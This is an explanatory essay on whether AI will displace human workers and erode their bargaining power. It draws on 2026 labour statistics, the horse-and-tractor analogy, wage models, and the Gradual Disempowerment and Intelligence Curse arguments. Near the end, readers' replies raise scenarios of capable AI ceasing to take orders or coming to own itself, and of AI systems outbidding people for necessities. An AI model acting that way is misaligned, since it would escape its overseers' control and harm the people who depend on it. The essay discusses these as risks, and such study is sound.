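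American employment shows no sign of a collapse. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the unemployment rate for November is 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Average hourly earnings rose 3.0 per cent over the year to $38.10, not adjusted for inflation. But payrolls fell by 6,000, when economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment fell partly because fewer people were looking for work. The share of adults in the labour force dropped from 62.5 to 61.8 per cent over the year, which retirement could explain as easily as AI.

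The labour share looks much worse. It fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that this is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Leontief forecast such a fall in 1983, but AI can't have caused most of it. The decline began in 2001, as the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech covered in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, long before ChatGPT.

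The economics writer Noah Smith collected evidence on AI and jobs in "AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs", published on his blog Noahpinion in September 2026. The employment rate for people of prime working age was close to its record high. Most firms in a Census Bureau survey reported that AI had not changed their headcount, and more of the others reported an increase than a decrease. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found that companies adopting more AI tended to hire, including at entry level. Hartley and colleagues (2026) found that people in jobs more exposed to AI were more afraid of losing them, but found no link between exposure and actual job loss.

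Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. Smith notes that the Census figures count firms, so one large employer cutting thousands of jobs weighs no more than a small one hiring two people. Growing companies may also be quicker to buy AI, in which case they would have hired anyway. Smith also cites an estimate by The Economist that AI has created about a million American jobs, against some 200,000 layoffs attributed to it. Many of the new jobs are in building and equipping data centres, and they could end when construction stops.

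Anthropic's own research is consistent with Smith's. Machine Learning Times quotes a report from the company that found "no systematic increase in unemployment for highly exposed workers since late 2022". Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was covering 33 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, though in theory it could cover nearly all of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI now doubts that AI will bring a jobs apocalypse. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years.

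### Why steady employment can't rule out sudden replacement

Smith's evidence counts against claims that mass replacement has already begun or that a job disappears once AI can do some of its tasks. It is much weaker evidence against Jones, whose argument implies that employment will look normal until shortly before it falls. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that for six centuries before 1900 the number of horses per person held steady or rose, first in England and later in America, and that every forecast of horses' demise up to then had been wrong.

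An invented example shows how this could happen to people. A job consists of ten one-hour tasks. AI takes over nine of them, so one worker can finish ten times as much. If customers buy ten times as much, the firm employs as many people as before and may well pay them more. The employment figures stay good until AI learns the tenth task, and then the firm needs nobody.

Different jobs would reach the last step at different times, however, as horses did in different kinds of work. New York's last horse-drawn trolley ran in 1917 and its last fire horses retired in 1922, according to Microsoft, while horses on many farms had decades of work left. Horses were replaced quickly in each use, but replacing them across the whcountry took much longer. If AI replaces workers in the same way, particular occupations should collapse well before total employment changes, so they are the better place to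 look for early signs. Translators are an obvious occupation to check, and Smith reports that there are about as many of them as in 2022.

That is some evidence against the fastest forecasts. Amodei's forecast has a deadline, so unemployment figures will show within a few years whether it was right. Jones said only that he expects people to get much less than two decades, which is compatible with a good jobs report in 2026.

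## Why do AI-risk writers expect people to lose income and bargaining power?

Job figures for 2026 come from an economy where AI still does only part of most jobs. Writers on AI risk are more interested in a later economy, where machines do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, brought the horse comparison into their debate with a passage headed "Of horses and men" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

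### Bostrom on wages and capital

Bostrom assumes that employers can copy machine workers quickly. They would then pay a person no more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job, which could be far less than a person needs to live on. Leontief and Grey had warned mainly of unemployment, but Bostrom writes of starvation and death. He notes that technology first complemented horses and later replaced them, and that many unwanted horses became dog food, leather and glue.

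In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he told Miles that digital minds could multiply so fast that their incomes would drop to subsistence level, which is probably lower for them than for a biological mind. People could then no longer support themselves by working, he said, and would most likely die out.

His history of the horse is a little too grim. He says only 2 million were left in America by the early 1950s, but there were probably around 8 million in 1950 and still more than 2 million in 1960. Slaughter also played a smaller part than he suggests. Olmstead and Rhode found that 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940, and that federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000 of them, or 6 per cent. The share rose later but never reached half. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, so most of the decline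 probably came from breeding fewer new ones.

Bostrom doesn't think people must meet the same end as horses, because people, unlike horses, own capital. He puts capital's share of world income at about 30 per cent and labour's at 70. If AI counts as capital and replaces all labour, capital's share would approach 100 per cent of a much larger total. As long as people own the machines, humanity as a whole would become enormously rich without earning any wages. Even a small holding would grow into a fortune, but some people have nothing to invest. In Denmark and Sweden, 30 per cent of the population report negative wealth. Bostrom thinks funded pensions and gifts from the newly rich might help. People can also organise politically, and a government they run could tax profits and pay everyone a pension.

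Rich owners might also pay extra for human work. American horse numbers recovered to almost 10 million because more Americans could afford to ride for pleasure. But nobody has built a full substitute for a riding horse. Bostrom expects that demand for real horses would fall further if a cheap device ran on hay and looked, smelled and behaved like a horse. The same doubt applies to Albrecht's floor for the labour share.

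### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Economists often answer this kind of argument with comparative advantage. Tim H.'s 2025 essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* applies the idea to a farm. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse therefore gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, although it is worse than the tractor at both jobs.

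Suppose the farmer has a horse, a tractor and 3 acres to plough, and can use any spare capacity to haul goods for money. Without the horse, the tractor ploughs for three-fifths of the day and then hauls 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has time to haul 30 ton-miles. Keeping the horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, and if those sell for less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without it. Clark made the same point about wages and feed.

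The example favours the horse by limiting the farmer to one tractor. A tractor can plough the acre a horse ploughs in a day in a fifth of the time, so a farmer who can hire more tractor time will never pay more for a day of the horse's work than a fifth of the price of a day's tractor hire. That limit falls as tractors get cheaper, even though the horse ploughs as much as before.

Machines also made horses cheaper to keep. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, so the value of a horse's work must have fallen faster than the cost of its upkeep, and Tim H. conceded in the comments that the essay had not explained why. Tim H.'s best answer was that feed made up half of daily upkeep or less, and that tractors did little to reduce the cost of stabling, vets and the farmer's time. The feed estimate came from an AI model, so it is weak evidence. Tim H. also accepted that this explanation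 weakens the comparison with people, because AI that could do every kind of work could cut living costs much more broadly than tractors did.

Another commenter suggested that horses had become less productive because cities rebuilt their roads for cars and left nowhere to tie up a horse. People could similarly become less productive if most of their colleagues were AIs.

Tim H. then sketched a toy model, in which total output is

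Y = H × L^α × K_h^(1−α) + R × K_r

Here L is human labour and K_h is the capital people work with, such as tools and vehicles. The rest of the capital, K_r, goes into robots that need no people. H measures technology that makes people more productive, R measures technology for full automation, and α is usually set at about two-thirds. Investors put capital wherever it earns most, so when R rises they move it from people to robots. With α at two-thirds, the wage is proportional to

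H^(3/2) / R^(1/2)

The wage therefore grows each year by one and a half times the growth rate of H, minus half the growth rate of R. Wages fall unless H grows at least a third as fast as R. If H grows by 2 per cent a year and R by 10 per cent, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year and capital per worker by about 12 per cent.

At that rate, a wage that starts at ten times subsistence would take about 115 years to fall to subsistence. If R grew by 30 per cent a year, it would take about 19 years. In the model, wages can fall below upkeep while technology for workers keeps improving, but the timing depends entirely on two growth rates that Tim H. assumed.

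### Tabarrok's case for people, and the replies

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human intellectual work, would not make human labour worthless. So many readers asked about horses that he wrote a second essay to answer them.

One of the arguments he was answering came from Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Barnett starts from a standard formula for output:

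Y = A × L^a × K^b

where A is technology, L labour and K capital. If AGI is a perfect substitute for human workers, it simply adds to L. Suppose a is two-thirds and AGI multiplies the labour supply by a thousand while capital and technology stay the same. Wages then fall to a tenth of their old level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages recover fully, provided a and b add up to 1. They add up to less if something else is scarce, such as good sites for factories, and then wages stay lower. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, quote Barnett's odds: roughly one in three that wages crash below subsistence before 2045, and two in three before 2125.

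Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, denies that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers. A perfect substitute would replace the same number of people in every job. An AI that can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute, and more of it increases how much an extra person can add to output, because people and AI can each specialise. He says engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, so horses had nothing to specialise in.

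His critics on the forum LessWrong replied that the supply of AI isn't fixed. One estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Hiring a person may free some AI time for other tasks, but the firm could get the same time by running another copy of the AI. Tim H.'s tractor is also an imperfect substitute, five times as good as the horse at ploughing and ten times as good at hauling, yet it still replaces the horse. If AI is an imperfect substitute for people, their work still has some value, but that value may be less than a living wage. Tabarrok partly concedes this when he says that people may produce more while the price of what they make falls even faster.

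He then argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital. Food has become cheap, but farmers still make a living because they drive the tractors. Wages also rose as the population grew, even though every new worker was a perfect substitute for an existing one. Barnett allows that faster innovation could more than make up for the damage AGI does to wages.

*Wages under superintelligence* disputes the part about capital. If AI gets more output than people do from each unit of capital, at every task, then people can't afford to compete for equipment. They are left with what they can earn without it, however fast the total stock of capital grows. Tim H.'s model gives a milder version of this result, in which total capital doesn't appear in the wage formula because any extra goes to the robots. The paper's result depends on AI having the advantage at every task, because if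 people get more than AI out of even a few kinds of equipment, somebody will profit by lending it to them.

Tabarrok's last argument is that people own the AI and will spend the gains on things other people can produce. Google made research far cheaper, he notes, but people spend little of the savings on Google itself and much more on restaurants and healthcare. Laws may also keep AI out of some occupations, and some buyers will want handmade goods. This is his best argument because it doesn't require people to outperform machines at anything. One critic thought it would hold even if robots looked and felt human and were better than people at everything.

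The replies to this argument were about ownership. One reader said it holds only if a very capable AI remains willing to take orders, and another expected some AIs to end up owning themselves. Even if AIs take orders and people still own them, most of the income would go first to the few people who own most of the AI. Everyone else would depend on what those owners like to buy, or on a government willing to tax the owners.

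### Why governments and firms might stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that citizens could become dependent in the same way. They give two reasons why economies and governments serve people fairly well today. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

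Governments have needed workers to run the economy, taxpayers to fund the state and soldiers to defend it. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. AI could remove each of these constraints. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and automated forces would not refuse orders.

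In the official series, labour's share of American income had fallen well below 60 per cent by 2026, although Kulveit and colleagues describe it as stable at around that level for over a century. If workers' bargaining power follows their share of income, it should already be weakening.

Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to companies, which have offered programmers free meals and laundry because good programmers were scarce. Their title, *The Intelligence Curse*, refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government funded by oil gains little from educating its citizens, and one funded by AI would gain even less, because oil eventually runs out. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes that the curse will have begun if rich countries start to depend on AI companies for revenue as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil supplies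 about 30 per cent of Norway's government revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

An older example is the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm much of the population, and *The Intelligence Curse* reports that economic inequality fell once mass infantry replaced the charioteers.

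These arguments use the same logic as the horse comparison but different examples. Drago and Laine echo Grey's title when they write that "humans need not apply", but their own analogy is with oil. Kulveit and colleagues compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the system they live in. The horse comparison only partly fits the question of power. Owners fed working horses because they needed them, and most horses had little other protection, whereas people also have votes, property and the ability to organise.

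### Could votes, property and protest survive the loss of work?

Norway is the best evidence that votes can protect people when the state has income that doesn't depend on their work. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per person. But oil provides less than a third of the government's revenue, and Norway still needs its workers, officials and soldiers, so its example can't show how voters would fare in a state that didn't need them.

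Kulveit and colleagues add that paying people out of AI profits may replace their lost income but further weaken their bargaining power, because they would depend on the state for money, whereas the state previously depended on them for taxes. Drago and Laine expect that a country that taxed AI heavily to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals. Bostrom was much more hopeful about the cost. He thought that after explosive growth, one country could support everyone on Earth with no larger a share of its income than many countries now spend on foreign aid. Drago and Laine, however, doubt that governments would want to pay for this even if they could afford it.

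Property may protect people less than Gans hoped when he suggested that workers could own the machines. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay by Millidge, points to the landed aristocracy, which owned almost all the capital before the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to industrialists. Humanity could likewise own everything at the start of an AI economy and still be overtaken. Drago and Laine predict nearly the opposite for the rich. They expect that once money can buy AI labour directly, owners will no longer need talented newcomers, and nobody will be able to displace them. People who own very little lose out under both predictions.

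The aristocracy's decline was a loss of relative position, so it doesn't show that owners would become poor. Bostrom says machines might earn higher returns than human investors, so that the human share of wealth shrinks towards zero while human wealth still grows in absolute terms. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They think it could become absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford even necessities. By then, people would also need courts and police to keep upholding their property rights.

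Protest has worked in at least one oil state. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and an autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's are generous because they fear revolt. So a government may look after people whose work it doesn't need, as long as it fears them.

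Drago and Laine reply that such a ruler can always go back to repression, and that surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. If they are right about drones, replacing soldiers and police matters more to people's political power than replacing office workers. Strikes would lose their force as jobs disappeared, but a government that still relied on human soldiers would have to worry about whether they would follow orders.

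A gradual loss of power would also give people time to react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they combine this gradual loss with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination needs explaining, because people who saw the loss coming while they still had some power might interrupt the progress. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't, and that AI companies will spend their growing wealth on influencing governments. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

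Drago and Laine think people can still change course. They want stronger democratic institutions, but *The Intelligence Curse* argues that these won't be stable unless people also stay economically useful. The book therefore calls for technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. In Tim H.'s model, such technology makes H grow faster, which protects wages only while H grows at least a third as fast as full automation.
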